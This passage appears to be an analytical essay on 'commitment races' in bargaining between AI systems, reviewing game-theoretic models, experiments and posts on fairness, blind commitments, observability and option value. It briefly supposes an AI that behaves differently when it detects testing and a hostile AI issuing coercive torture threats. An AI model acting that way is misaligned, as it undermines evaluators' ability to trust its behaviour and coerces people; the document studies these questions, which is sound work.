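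Soto thinks both arguments have the same kind of force. An agent that expects its counterpart to respond to its policy has reason to be stubborn, and one that expects its counterpart to be stubborn has reason to respond. Agents may resolve this differently because they begin with different expectations. A new AI system that believes most others are simulating it and responding would want to be stubborn, and it might avoid learning anything that could correct this belief, for fear of weakening its position.

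Yudkowsky denied that very intelligent agents would play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the higher level wins $9. He expects them to choose policies that give their opponents no reason to try to be more sophisticated. If he met somebody who did play that way, he would refuse every offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent became. Soto replied that this hurts the refuser as well as the opponent, because the refuser loses a dollar. He accepted that a superintelligence could adopt Yudkowsky's policy, but asked why most of them would.

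Yudkowsky had a general hunch that very capable agents would find a way out. Soto answered that some tasks get harder as the agent gets smarter. A stronger Go program can beat a human more easily, but beating a copy of itself gets no easier. Smarter bargainers will find better ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more than their share. Anyone who expects coordination to win has to assume that the first ability grows faster than the second.

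Yudkowsky has the stronger argument when strangers divide $10. Nothing about the situation suggests that Alice should get $7, and someone who considers that fair will meet few people who agree, whereas almost everyone thinks of an equal split. Soto's argument is more persuasive when more than one answer is defensible.

### When both claims are honest

Suppose again that Alice and Bob have $10 to divide, but that Bob now has no use for more than $5. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions now differ more than they did when his limit was $6. The Nash solution still gives $5 each, which maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of the most they could get, which is $10 for Alice and $5 for Bob. Two thirds of those amounts adds up to $10, so Alice gets $6.67 and Bob gets $3.33.

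A reasonable person could defend either. Bob can say that the cap rules out only divisions that would have given him more than half, which he was never going to get, so it shouldn't reduce his share. Alice can say that Bob would get everything he could want while she would get only half of what she could.

If each side treats its own formula as the standard of fairness, and both have committed to automatically punishing anyone who asks for more than the fair amount, as in Kokotajlo's example, every such bargain fails. Under the acceptance rule, most succeed. When Alice asks for $6.67, Bob accepts just under 75% of the time (5/6.67), so she averages just under $5 and he averages about $2.50. When Bob proposes, he asks for $5 where Alice thinks $3.33 is fair, and she refuses about a third of the time. The rule causes these failures even when neither side is trying to exploit the other.

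Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for agents with different ideas of fairness can reduce the waste. Each side lists outcomes, starting with the one it thinks fair and getting steadily worse for both, but mostly for itself. Suppose that for every dollar a party gives up on its own list, the other loses ten cents. If Alice's list starts at $6.67 for her and $3.33 for Bob, and Bob's starts at $5 each, the lists meet after each has given up about $1.85, at $4.81 for Alice and $3.15 for Bob. This wastes about $2, but they still reach a deal. Each ends up slightly worse off than if it had accepted the other's idea of fairness, so neither gains by pretending to have a more selfish idea than it really has.

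DiGiovanni accepts that this works once both sides have agreed to it, but he doubts that both would agree. He imagines a friendly AI, Friendly, and a misaligned one, Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down in an ordinary confrontation, and it doesn't mind conflict very much. It also reasons that if it joins the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst kind of conflict is ruled out and will make a more aggressive demand, so it stays out. Friendly could promise not to ask for more if Clippy joins, but to believe the promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded under different beliefs, which DiGiovanni says may be harder than verifying most commitments. He also suspects that Clippy is overconfident that Friendly will back down, though he says that would need its own argument.

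The same difficulty applies to other ways of softening a demand after a clash. If Bob's program lowers its demand whenever the two sides' demands are incompatible, Alice has a reason to write a program that demands more from programs like his. DiGiovanni mentions one design that avoids this problem, the renegotiation program. It departs from its ordinary behaviour only if the other side's program would have made the same demands against a version that doesn't renegotiate. If Alice's program demands more because Bob's can renegotiate, Bob's program won't soften its demand.

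Some people hope that updateless agents could avoid such clashes without committing to anything, by doing whatever a wiser version of their past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni thinks this may handle the case where a party had never considered the other's formula. If Alice had never heard of the Nash solution, she could accept it when she meets Bob, because she would have allowed for it had she known of it. Even this assumes that she can still reason this way when the stakes are high and that Bob believes she does. But it doesn't help when Alice has deliberately kept her demand independent of Bob's because adapting to him would weaken her position. If two updateless agents both do this, they are playing Chicken without responding to each other's choices, and each will drive straight on if it began with a strong enough belief that the other would swerve.

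### Lee's proposal and its exception

Knight Lee's 2025 proposal, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), tried to make blind commitments harmless. Lee claims that nobody needs to hurry, because the main deadline is the moment a party looks at the other's commitment, and until then it can think for as long as it likes. Lee therefore proposes that both sides choose their claims carefully without looking at each other's, and attach a penalty that grows with the overlap between the claims.

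In Lee's example, translated into dollars, Alice and Bob each claim $5.10. Each has also committed to destroy whatever the other takes above $4.90, and then to destroy another five cents of the other's money for every ten cents by which its own share falls short of $5.10. They take $5 each and cut each other down to $4.90. Both are now 20 cents short, so both lose another ten cents. That leaves them 30 cents short, which leads to further cuts until they settle at $4.70 each.

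If the parties split the money equally before the penalties whenever their claims overlap, the same rule leaves each with $3.80 when both claim $6 and $1.80 when both claim $8. In the basic $10 case, both get nothing if both demand $8.

The scheme needs the extra penalty for falling short, even though it may look vindictive. Without it, a party could claim $7 at no risk. It would get $7 from someone timid enough to have claimed only $3, and against anyone else it would be cut to $4.90, the most it could have got from them anyway.

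Lee at first gave this a 75% chance of working. The worry then was that a party, while still thinking about its own commitment, might accidentally imagine the other's too accurately. Three days later Lee reported the potentially fatal flaw already described, which is the temptation to make an exception for agents that committed before they could foresee one's policy. In the $10 case, making that exception raises what Bob gets from such agents from $1.25 to $2.

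The exception causes trouble when everyone adds it. An early committer that can't read any individual's policy may still have a rough idea of how often agents in general yield. If a hundred potential counterparts follow the acceptance rule and Bob alone switches to yielding, the average acceptance rate rises only from 62.5% to 62.9%, and no demander will notice. If all hundred switch, it rises to 100%, and committing to demand $8 in ignorance pays $8. Refusal here works like a public good, because everyone benefits when others refuse but each agent does better by yielding.

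After finding the flaw, Lee claimed only that the penalty scheme could stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster once a race had happened.

### Greedy demands under natural selection

Ellingsen's 1997 model uses evolution in place of foresight. The model suits this dispute because its obstinate agents never respond to anyone. When $10 is being divided, its sophisticated agents accept $2 if the other agent insists on $8, and two sophisticated agents split the money equally.

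Greedy agents that can't be deterred can still die out. An obstinate agent that demands $8 gets $8 from sophisticated agents and nothing from those who insist on $5. If fewer than 62.5% of the population are sophisticated, it averages less than $5, and its strategy becomes less common. This is the same break-even rate as before, but no agent needs to know it. The greediest possible demand, for all $10, breaks even when half the population is sophisticated. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) reports Ellingsen's result that the stable populations are those in which more than half the agents insist on exactly $5 and the rest are sophisticated. The break-even rate for the $10 demand explains why more than half must insist on $5.

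So an agent that never responds to refusal is less of a problem for the first objection than it seemed, provided enough agents insist on fairness and selection has time to work. Khan reaches a similar result in a different evolutionary model, where the only stable state that survives invasion by new behaviour is everyone demanding half.

The weak point is that the fair obstinate agents do no better than the sophisticated ones, since both get 5 from every meeting as long as nobody is greedy. Selection therefore does not keep the fair obstinate agents in the majority, and their share can drift down by chance until greedy demands become advantageous. The sophisticated agents free-ride on the fair obstinate ones, just as Bob does when he adds Lee's exception.

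Dawid and Dermietzel simulated Ellingsen's model with 100 agents over 50,000 rounds. Agents occasionally copied more successful strategies, but in 1% of updates they picked one at random instead. With only obstinate strategies available, nearly everyone soon demanded half, and this held under every variation they tried. When they added the sophisticated strategy, the equal split became unstable, with repeated periods of disagreement and of demands well away from half. How unstable it was depended on details such as how often agents updated and how many others they could observe. Ellingsen's analytical solution had a single, fair outcome, but a little persistent noise produced long unfair episodes.

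Their version of the game also has another equilibrium, in which everyone demands the whole pie and gets nothing. No agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, because an opponent who insists on everything leaves nothing to take. This equilibrium isn't stable in the sense that the equal split is, but it shows that an outcome can be terrible even when nobody can gain by deviating.

Uncertainty about the size of the pie weakens fairness in another way. Suppose it is equally likely to be $8 or $12. Two agents who always insist on $5 clash whenever it is $8, while an agent that adapts to the other's demand accepts the remaining $3 and avoids the clash. Adaptable agents become more common in Ellingsen's noisy environments and, in the words of the 1995 version, "flexibility attracts greediness". People rarely bargain over a known number of dollars, so this case seems more realistic.

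For AI systems, the evolutionary argument also requires that their training or earlier dealings resemble the bargains that matter. DiGiovanni points out that the best bargaining method depends on whom an agent meets, and that different AI systems may have met very different counterparts in earlier, less important interactions. A system that had dealt with yielders would have learned to demand $8, and one that had dealt with refusers would have learned to insist on $5. Although each would be well adapted to its own history, they would get nothing in their first important bargain with each other.

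## Second objection: a commitment that nobody can see or check has no force

So far we have assumed that Bob learns of Alice's commitment before he acts. If he doesn't, he can't react to it, so it makes no difference whether he is a yielder or a refuser, and Alice gains nothing by committing herself.

A reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side finds out about it, and that the other side can often avoid finding out. In Chicken, Alice can throw her steering wheel out of the window to make Bob swerve. But if Bob is wearing a blindfold, he won't know she has done it, so it can't make him swerve. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel.

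Blindfolded drivers may still crash, so the reader suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved. If both drivers have one, they are back in ordinary Chicken and can react to each other's driving. But throwing away the wheel still gains them nothing, because the scanner detects only swerving.

The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote much of the early theory of threats and bargaining. Huck and Müller (1998) summarise his view in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* as being that a commitment brings an advantage only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. Schelling also pointed out that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. The blindfolded driver deliberately makes himself similarly hard to deter by preventing himself from seeing the threat.

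When neither side can see the other's commitment, there is no reason to make one, but there can still be a reason to be greedy. Suppose Alice and Bob each write down a claim to part of $10 without seeing the other's. Each gets what they claimed if the claims total $10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Alice does better claiming $8 than $5 if she thinks it more than 62.5% likely that Bob has claimed only $2. Bob does better claiming $2 than $5 if he thinks it more than 60% likely that Alice has claimed $8. If both expect Alice to claim $8 and Bob to claim $2, Alice gets her $8 without committing to anything.

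Still, neither of them has to hurry before writing down a claim, and haste was what worried Kokotajlo most.

### When the other side sees the first move imperfectly

Blindfolds are an extreme case. More often, the other side gets imperfect information about a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even this imperfection is enough to destroy the advantage of moving first.

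His example comes from the theory of markets, where a firm that visibly commits to a large output can push its rival into producing less. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower holds back | Follower produces normally |
|---|---|---|
| Leader floods the market | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces normally | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

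If the firms choose at the same time, the leader produces normally, because that earns it one more than flooding the market would, whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is to produce normally too, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the leader floods the market. The follower then holds back, because that earns it 2 rather than 1, and the leader gets 5.

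Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. The firms then cannot settle into a pattern in which the leader always floods the market. If the follower knows that the leader always does so, it knows that any report of normal output is false, so it ignores the reports and always holds back. But then the leader can get 6 by producing normally, so it would stop flooding the market.

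If the leader always produces the normal amount, neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The follower treats any report of flooding as a mistake and ignores it, and a leader that did flood the market would get 3 instead of 4. So if neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is the one they would have reached by choosing at the same time.

Bagwell showed that when the first move is observed imperfectly, the game has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibria (those in which nobody randomises) as the simultaneous game. This holds however small the noise in the observation is, provided that the follower always has a single best reply.

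van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ignoring strategies that involve randomising. In the example, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader floods the market 99% of the time. A report of normal output is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower doesn't mind which way it responds. It holds back after 49% of such reports, which is just enough to leave the leader indifferent between its two options. The leader averages 4.99.

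| Accuracy of the report | How often the leader floods the market | How often the follower holds back after a report of normal output | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 75% | up to 75% | 0% | 4.50 |
| 60% | 0% | 100% normal output, whatever the report | 4.00 |

The leader keeps half of its advantage even when only 75% of reports are accurate. Below that level, this kind of equilibrium disappears, leaving only the simultaneous outcome.

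Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of which equilibrium rational players would choose, and it selects the one that favours the leader. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that in games with more players, too, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation nearly always survives when observation is slightly noisy.

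Players may not reach the outcome that favours the leader by trial and error. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, compared several models in which people learn, imitate one another or switch to whatever currently works best. Only one always led to that outcome, and it required what they considered somewhat unrealistic assumptions about what people know. In their models of finite populations, the outcome of simultaneous play prevails in the long run if the population is large enough, which with 1% noise means more than 100 people.

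### Why the theorem matters less for commitment races

In Bagwell's market, the simultaneous game has a single equilibrium, which the leader dislikes. The $10 game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the first, Alice and Bob both claim 5. In the second, Alice claims 8 and Bob claims 2. Both remain equilibria when Bob's report of Alice's claim is noisy. In the second, Bob takes 2 whatever the report says, because he is already certain that Alice will demand 8. Bagwell's theorem therefore doesn't rule out the outcome an early committer hopes for.

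The theorem also holds only if the follower is certain what the leader will do. If leaders sometimes slip, a surprising report may well be true. Suppose a leader who intends to flood the market produces normally by mistake 2% of the time, and reports are wrong 1% of the time. Then about two thirds of the reports of normal output are correct, and the follower should believe them. Oechssler and Schlag mention a result by Adolph that such mistakes restore the value of commitment.

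Bob is much less certain than this about a stranger. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that Alice has committed to 8, he learns a lot from a report that she has, even if such reports are sometimes wrong.

The same point applies when looking costs money. John Morgan and Felix Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) studies games in which the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, but only by paying a small cost. It shows that in many standard games the payoffs are then the same as if the follower couldn't look at all. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay even a cent to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to commit to anything it wouldn't otherwise do.

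Morgan and Vardy (2007), in *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly*, found that commitment loses all its value in a game where a rival can pay to observe how much effort the leader made, but keeps its value in a similar game where the rival can pay to observe how effective the effort was. A likely reason is that effectiveness depends partly on luck, so even a rival who has correctly guessed the effort has something to learn. The 2013 paper found that commitment regains its value if the players are prone to error instead of perfectly rational.

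In the $10 case, suppose 30% of the people Bob meets have committed to claiming $8, and the rest ask for $5. If he always claims $5 without looking, he averages $3.50. If he looks first and adapts, he averages $4.10, so he should be willing to pay up to 60 cents to look. If 60% have committed, looking is worth $1.20 to him. It is worth nothing if he is already certain whether the other person has committed. A small cost of looking therefore protects him only if he already knows what he would find.

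### Huck and Müller's experiment

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim on students at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. The payoffs had the same structure as Bagwell's. A leader who committed could earn 4.80 German marks if the follower gave in, compared with 3.20 if both played the simultaneous outcome. They left out any option that paid both players equally so that fairness would matter less.

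They put forty students in each of three groups. In one, followers saw the leader's actual choice. In the other two, followers saw a report of it, which was wrong 1% of the time in one group and 10% in the other. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn to decide whether the report on the outside would be true. Followers chose before opening the envelope. Everyone played five rounds against different opponents, and a further 22 students played ten rounds with 10% noise.

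| Noise in the report | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The commitments usually worked. In the noisy games, followers who received a report that the leader had committed refused to give in only 16 times out of 212, or 7.5%. They refused about 10% of the time when they could see the choice directly. Followers simply treated the report as true, and leaders learned that they did. (In the group without noise, one follower punished every leader who committed, in all the rounds after the first, much as a refuser would.)

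This is good evidence that people don't follow Bagwell's reasoning once they have some experience, but weaker evidence about a bargain that happens only once. In the first round, with 10% noise, most leaders didn't try to commit, and they took several rounds to discover that committing benefited them. If the most important bargain between two AI systems is also their first, they won't have earlier rounds to learn from, although they may have learned the same lesson elsewhere.

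In these experiments, only one side could commit, and the other had little reason to resist. The experiments show that a commitment can work even when the report of it is slightly unreliable, but they don't show how often people would give in to a demand for $8 out of $10.

### What Bob would have to check

Kokotajlo pointed out that Alice may be able to bind herself just by altering her own code, but Bob still has to find out about the change and be convinced that it binds her.

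Another reader of his post pointed out that a commitment can be less binding than it looks. Alice can throw away her steering wheel while relying on a friend to jump in with a spare at the last minute. Likewise, a person or another program might be able to restore an earlier version of an AI, with no sign of this in the AI's code. Bob would have to rule out such backups, and he would also need evidence that the code he has inspected is the code Alice will run.

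Even with a complete and genuine copy, Bob might not be able to predict what she will do. The behaviour of today's leading AI systems comes mostly from enormous numbers of learned parameters, and nobody can work out how such a system will bargain just by inspecting them. He could run the copy in mock negotiations. If it never backs down in 100 of them, he can be about 95% confident that it backs down less than 3% of the time in negotiations like those. But he can be less confident about the real negotiation, especially if the system can tell when somebody is testing it.

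Recent work on commitment races has tended to assume that agents can check each other's commitments. In Lee's *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, agents read and verify each other's commitments by simulating each other. DiGiovanni's 2026 model likewise assumes that both sides come to know each other's procedures. These assumptions are reasonable for studying what agents do once they have this knowledge, but they are not evidence that one AI system can check another.

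Lee does mention one limit, that an agent using a vast amount of computing power to decide what to commit to may become too complicated for the others to simulate. Everyone would like the parties to think for longer before committing, but doing so could make their commitments harder to check.

However, Bob may yield without proof that Alice is committed. Suppose he thinks that if he holds out, Alice will either back down and split the money equally or stand firm and leave them both with nothing. If Bob is a yielder, he takes the $2 when he thinks it more than 60% likely that she will stand firm. If a clash instead costs each of them $10, he takes it when he thinks that chance is above 20%. The worse a clash would be, the weaker the evidence Alice needs to frighten him, so a shaky method of verification may be enough in the cases that matter most.

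But Alice has to consider everyone she might meet. Suppose four in five counterparts learn of her demand, four in five of those find it credible, and everyone else insists on 5. Then only 64% might give in, and she needs 62.5% of all counterparts to do so, so nearly all of the 64% would have to yield. If she would lose 10 in a clash, she needs 83%, and the demand can't benefit her even if all of the 64% yield.

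Sometimes Bob also needs to know whether Alice committed first. If he yields to anyone who has committed, he only needs to know that she can't back down now. But if he makes Lee's exception, and yields only to those who committed before they could foresee the exception, he has to know what Alice knew when she committed. A timestamp can show when she changed her code but not what she had already predicted about Bob, and she has good reason to pretend that she hadn't thought about him.

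### Refusing to look is also a commitment

Kokotajlo's main reply to the blindfold argument was that putting on a blindfold looks a lot like making a commitment. A driver who puts one on has decided to act on what he already believes, hoping that others will notice and adjust.

A calculation supports him. Suppose Bob refuses to look at demands and always claims 5. He gets 5 from everyone who notices this and asks for no more than half, and nothing from those who demand 8 anyway. A strict threat-ignorer gets the same payoffs, so refusing to look is worthwhile only if it deters as large a share of demanders as ignoring threats does. Bob also gives up the gentler policy of accepting a demand for 8 5/8 of the time, because he no longer knows what others demand.

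The blindfold has to be visible as well. If Alice doesn't know that Bob can't see her, she will throw out her steering wheel anyway. Kokotajlo argued that a driver with a blindfold and a laser scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold, because the scanner lets its driver react. The reader answered that leaving the scanner at home likewise helps only if the other driver knows about it. The outcome again depends on what each driver can see, and two drivers who guess wrongly about each other's equipment can still crash.

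One proposal is a commitment system that discourages agents from revealing their commitments early. Each commitment has a time at which it becomes final, and anyone who learns its content before then can cancel it. If Alice shows Bob her demand early, hoping he will adapt to it, she also gives him the power to cancel it. The aim is to confine the race to the very beginning, so that being fast is no advantage afterwards. But this would require all the agents to use the system and be unable to make binding commitments outside it.

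Refusing to look is harder when the parties can simulate each other. The reader argued that either side can close the channel by choosing not to simulate the other, so that no bargain takes place unless both expect to gain from it. Kokotajlo replied that this closes the channel in only one direction. If Bob doesn't simulate Alice, she can still simulate him and may learn what he has decided without his telling her. This helps him if he wants her to know that he won't give in. But if he would give in to a demand he merely expects, she may learn that too.

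Lee thought it would be easy to avoid simulating anyone dangerous. An intelligent agent is the product of a long, complicated process, such as evolution, and Bob can decline to simulate the whole process. But Lee's opening story shows how somebody might simulate a dangerous agent by accident. In 2050, people with a friendly superintelligence run simulations of how history could have gone differently, out of curiosity. In one, they find a hostile AI that knows it may be in a simulation and threatens to torture its observers, in some other part of the universe, unless they make paperclips. They check its code and find that the threat is sincere.

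The story is far-fetched, but the people in it had no interest in bargaining when they started looking. More ordinary reasons to look are common. Alice and Bob can hardly trade without each learning what the other wants and can deliver, and much of that information also helps predict what the other will insist on. So a party that cuts itself off from threats usually cuts itself off from useful information too. The next objection concerns how much that information is worth.

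A sealed-bid auction comes close to the conditions under which the objection holds. Nobody can gain by binding themselves to a bid early, since the rules hide all the bids until the end, everyone knows this, and the bidders lose little by not seeing each other's bids. Two AI systems that negotiate for rival companies every week are far from these conditions, because they see each other's offers, have good reasons to study each other, and would struggle to convince anyone that they weren't looking.

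## Third objection: waiting to learn is worth more than moving first

An agent that binds itself early gives up the chance to act on anything it learns later. A reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that this loss is easy to underestimate. People are reluctant to swear oaths even though they can break one and lose only some of their reputation, so an agent that really couldn't break its commitments should be far more reluctant to make them.

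Kokotajlo's experience supports waiting to learn. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He later said he was glad he had no way to bind himself to this, because he thought every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led him to behave disastrously. He was not sure of this and had no clear example, but the episode made him more suspicious of commitments in general, including ones that look good.

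### Commitment against flexibility

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. A firm that builds a large factory to make its rival hold back must build before it knows what its costs or demand will be. A firm that waits can build a lot if the news is good and little if it is bad. Economists call the extra value of keeping that choice open the option value of waiting.

Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, weighed the value of waiting to learn against the advantage of moving first. According to Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, they found that a firm prefers to commit as long as uncertainty is small, but does not commit at all once uncertainty is large enough.

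A market like the one in Ruble's numerical example shows where the switch happens. The price is $1 minus 10 cents for every 100 units the two firms sell. Capacity costs 50 cents a unit today, and tomorrow it will cost either more or less, with equal chance. The rival always waits until tomorrow and then adapts. The leader's average profits are:

| Change in the cost tomorrow | Build everything today | Wait | Build some today and add more tomorrow if it is cheap |
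|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents up or down | $31.25 | $28.89 | $31.25 |
| 20 cents up or down | $31.25 | $32.22 | $32.85 |
| 35 cents up or down | $27.55 | $41.39 | $41.55 |

Waiting earns more than full commitment once the cost can move by about 18 cents. But a leader that can build in stages never does worse than one that waits. Ruble credits the economist Maggi with the more general result that some early commitment pays unless the news could be so bad that neither firm would want to produce. The gain can be tiny, as in the last row, where the leader builds only 75 units today and earns 16 cents more than if it had waited.

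Ruble also studies a leader that buys capacity continuously as conditions change. The leader buys just enough at each moment to keep its rival from entering, and completes the investment only when conditions are good enough. So uncertainty changes how a firm commits more than whether it does. The same is true when two parties divide a sum of money.

### When the sum may be $10 or $6

Suppose Alice and Bob will have either $10 or $6 to divide, with equal chance, and don't yet know which. If they wait and then split the money equally, each gets $5 or $3, an average of $4. If Alice instead binds herself now to demand $8, Bob can't meet her demand when the sum is $6. Even if he yields whenever the sum is $10, she gets $8 half the time and nothing otherwise, so she averages $4, the same as if she had waited. If each side loses $10 in a clash, she averages −$1 at best.

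| What Alice does now | Gets if the sum is $10 and Bob yields | Gets if the sum is $6 and Bob yields | Average | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for an equal split | 5 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Demands $8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Demands $5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 68% |
| Demands 80% of the sum | 8 | 4.80 | 6.40 | 62.5% |

Uncertainty about the sum therefore defeats the crude demand but does not affect the flexible one, which still breaks even if 62.5% of counterparts yield. Even a fixed demand works fairly well if Alice keeps it below the smallest possible sum. If she is 90% sure that the sum will be $10, the demand for $8 breaks even if 67% of counterparts yield, not much more than before.

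In *Preemption or Wait and See?*, Güth and Ritzberger (1999) analysed bargaining in which each party can either commit to a demand before learning the size of the sum to be divided or wait until both can see it. If the parties demand early and the sum turns out too small, talks can break down. Güth and Ritzberger found that the parties still commit early when uncertainty is small enough. When it is larger, the outcome depends on how likely the different sums are and on how much the parties dislike risk.

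*On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* (2002) is less comforting. When uncertainty is small, its version of the game has two strict equilibria, and in each of them one party takes almost everything. For example, the sum might be anything from $9.90 to $10.10. If Alice commits to $9.90, Bob can wait and collect whatever is left, about 10 cents on average. If he makes a firm demand instead, he can average at most 5 cents. And as long as Bob waits, Alice can't do better than $9.90. The division is much more balanced when the parties can commit only to making the first offer, but in every version somebody commits despite the risk.

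A demand for a percentage works only if both sides can see the sum. If only Bob can, he may claim it is $6 when it is $10, and Alice has to find a way to check. A flexible commitment also covers only the facts its maker thought of. One suggestion was that agents could simply attach conditions to their commitments, such as "unless I meet an agent with commitment X". Kokotajlo replied that choosing the conditions takes a long time. While working through them, an agent may realise that some other agent will threaten it whatever it commits to. A narrow consequentialist will then add an exception for that agent, which is what the threatener wanted.

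### Why each party still gains by moving sooner

Kokotajlo accepts that learning is valuable but disputes that its value will stop each party from trying to commit a little sooner than the others. *The Commitment Races problem* compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or let it grow. Both want the pot to grow, but each wants to take it one turn before the other does, and players who reason backwards from the last turn take it on the first.

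The $10 case gives a rough idea of what learning is worth. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that 50% or 90% of counterparts yield. Demanding $8 now brings her $8 × 70% = $5.60 on average, which beats the $5 from a fair split. If she can first find out which figure is right, she demands $8 when it is 90%, averaging $7.20, and settles for $5 when it is 50%. Her overall average is then $6.10, which is 50 cents more than she gets by committing at once.

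However, Bob might commit to $8 while Alice is finding out, which would leave her with $2. A 12% chance of this is enough to cancel the 50 cents. Option value slows the race only when a party can wait with little risk that someone else will move first, and a party that fears a race will rarely feel that safe. Waiting also doesn't make Alice any kinder, since half the time she learns that she should demand $8.

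Waiting can also make the sum bigger, for example if the parties discover a better way to cooperate. Suppose a month of thought would turn $10 into $12, so that each party would get $6. If Alice expects 80% of counterparts to yield, she expects to get $6.40 on average by demanding $8 now. She therefore makes the demand, although everyone together would be better off if nobody did.

In markets, it is sometimes better to move second. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, study two firms in which the second to enter has lower costs. Under some market conditions, each firm waits, hoping the other will go first. In *A Competitive Duopoly where Information Spillovers can be Mutually Advantageous*, the follower learns about demand by watching the leader, and both firms can end up better off than if they had raced. Two parties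 dividing $10 have no such reason to wait, since a follower who learns that the other has demanded $8 gets only $2. In a large population, though, agents that have not yet committed can watch how others' demands fare. If the earliest demands mostly end in clashes, the remaining agents can learn from them without clashing themselves.

Similarity between agents may also discourage them from rushing to commit. In a 2009 discussion, someone pointed out that an agent can't always gain by thinking less than its opponent, because the opponent may be deciding to think less for the same reasons. Suppose Bob mirrors Alice's choice with some probability and otherwise waits and yields. If that probability is above 37.5%, demanding $8 is worth less to Alice than the $5 she gets by waiting. Wei Dai saw this as a potential way out of the race, but thought that using arguments like this to decide how long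 an AI should think before it commits would be a "really hairy thing".

### Committing only to postpone

If early commitments are dangerous because they are made in ignorance, an agent could make an early commitment that leaves the important questions open. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI might commit to not thinking in detail about bargaining, and especially not about what hostile agents are likely to do, until it has found bargaining principles it trusts. Meanwhile it would keep learning about everything else. DiGiovanni also favours leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to wiser AI systems later, and thinks people should concentrate now on safeguards that limit the damage when strategies are incompatible.

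Being wrong about this is much safer than being wrong about a demand for $8. But an agent may not be able to avoid the subject. Lee's later worry about *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, that a mind may imagine its adversary by accident, applies here too. Any serious study of fairness involves asking what other agents would accept, which easily leads to asking what they would insist on. Kokotajlo thinks that even reasoning about trade between parties who never communicate is, in some sense, already taking part in it.

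If an agent tries to protect itself by promising to disregard anything it imagines by accident, it adopts a policy of ignoring some threats it knows about. So it is a refuser after all, and it has settled one of the main questions it meant to postpone.

Counterparts can also refuse to wait. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, one participant imagined an AI car buyer that calls the deal off if the seller spends more than ten steps of computation on it. Another pointed out that human salespeople use the same trick when they say a price is good only today. Suppose Bob is still postponing when Alice demands $8 and gives him a second to answer. If he accepts whenever he hasn't finished thinking, Alice should always give him only a second. If he refuses, he is following Parfit's strict policy until he finishes thinking. He needs a rule for the meantime, and Yudkowsky's, which accepts just under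 5/8 of the time, is a reasonable candidate.

So postponing suits some bargains much better than others. An AI can probably put off dealing with distant civilisations that it knows only by reasoning about them, since they can't reach it, but it can't put off dealing with a rival that is already making demands. Kokotajlo's doubt about Yudkowsky's rule also applies to the rule of postponing, since the AI systems people build may not follow it.

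### Possibilities nobody had thought of

The example with $10 or $6 assumes that Alice knows which possibilities she is uncertain between. Her ignorance is more awkward if she hasn't thought of a possibility at all. Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what an updateless agent should do when it discovers such a possibility after committing.

Updateless agents can be closed-minded or open-minded when they think of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan and ignores the possibility. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it had thought of everything it has thought of now, and follows the policy that looks best given those probabilities. It is still updateless in that it doesn't adjust these probabilities to its observations in the ordinary way.

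Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor. She loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if she swerves while the predictor drives straight, and loses nothing if the predictor swerves. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly and chooses its best reply. If her policy is to always drive straight, it swerves, so this is her best policy against a normal predictor. But there may also be "crazy" predictors that drive straight whatever her policy is. If p is the chance of meeting one, Alice loses 10p on average by always driving straight. If she instead swerves whenever the predictor drives straight, both kinds will drive straight and she loses 1. She should therefore give way if p is above 1/10.

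Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, commits to driving straight, and then sees the other car coming straight at her. Her old beliefs ruled this out. A closed-minded Alice keeps going, and if the predictor is crazy she crashes. An open-minded Alice realises that crazy predictors might exist. She may decide she should have given them a probability of 1/2 from the start. By that estimate, she would have lost 5 on average by driving straight, so she swerves.

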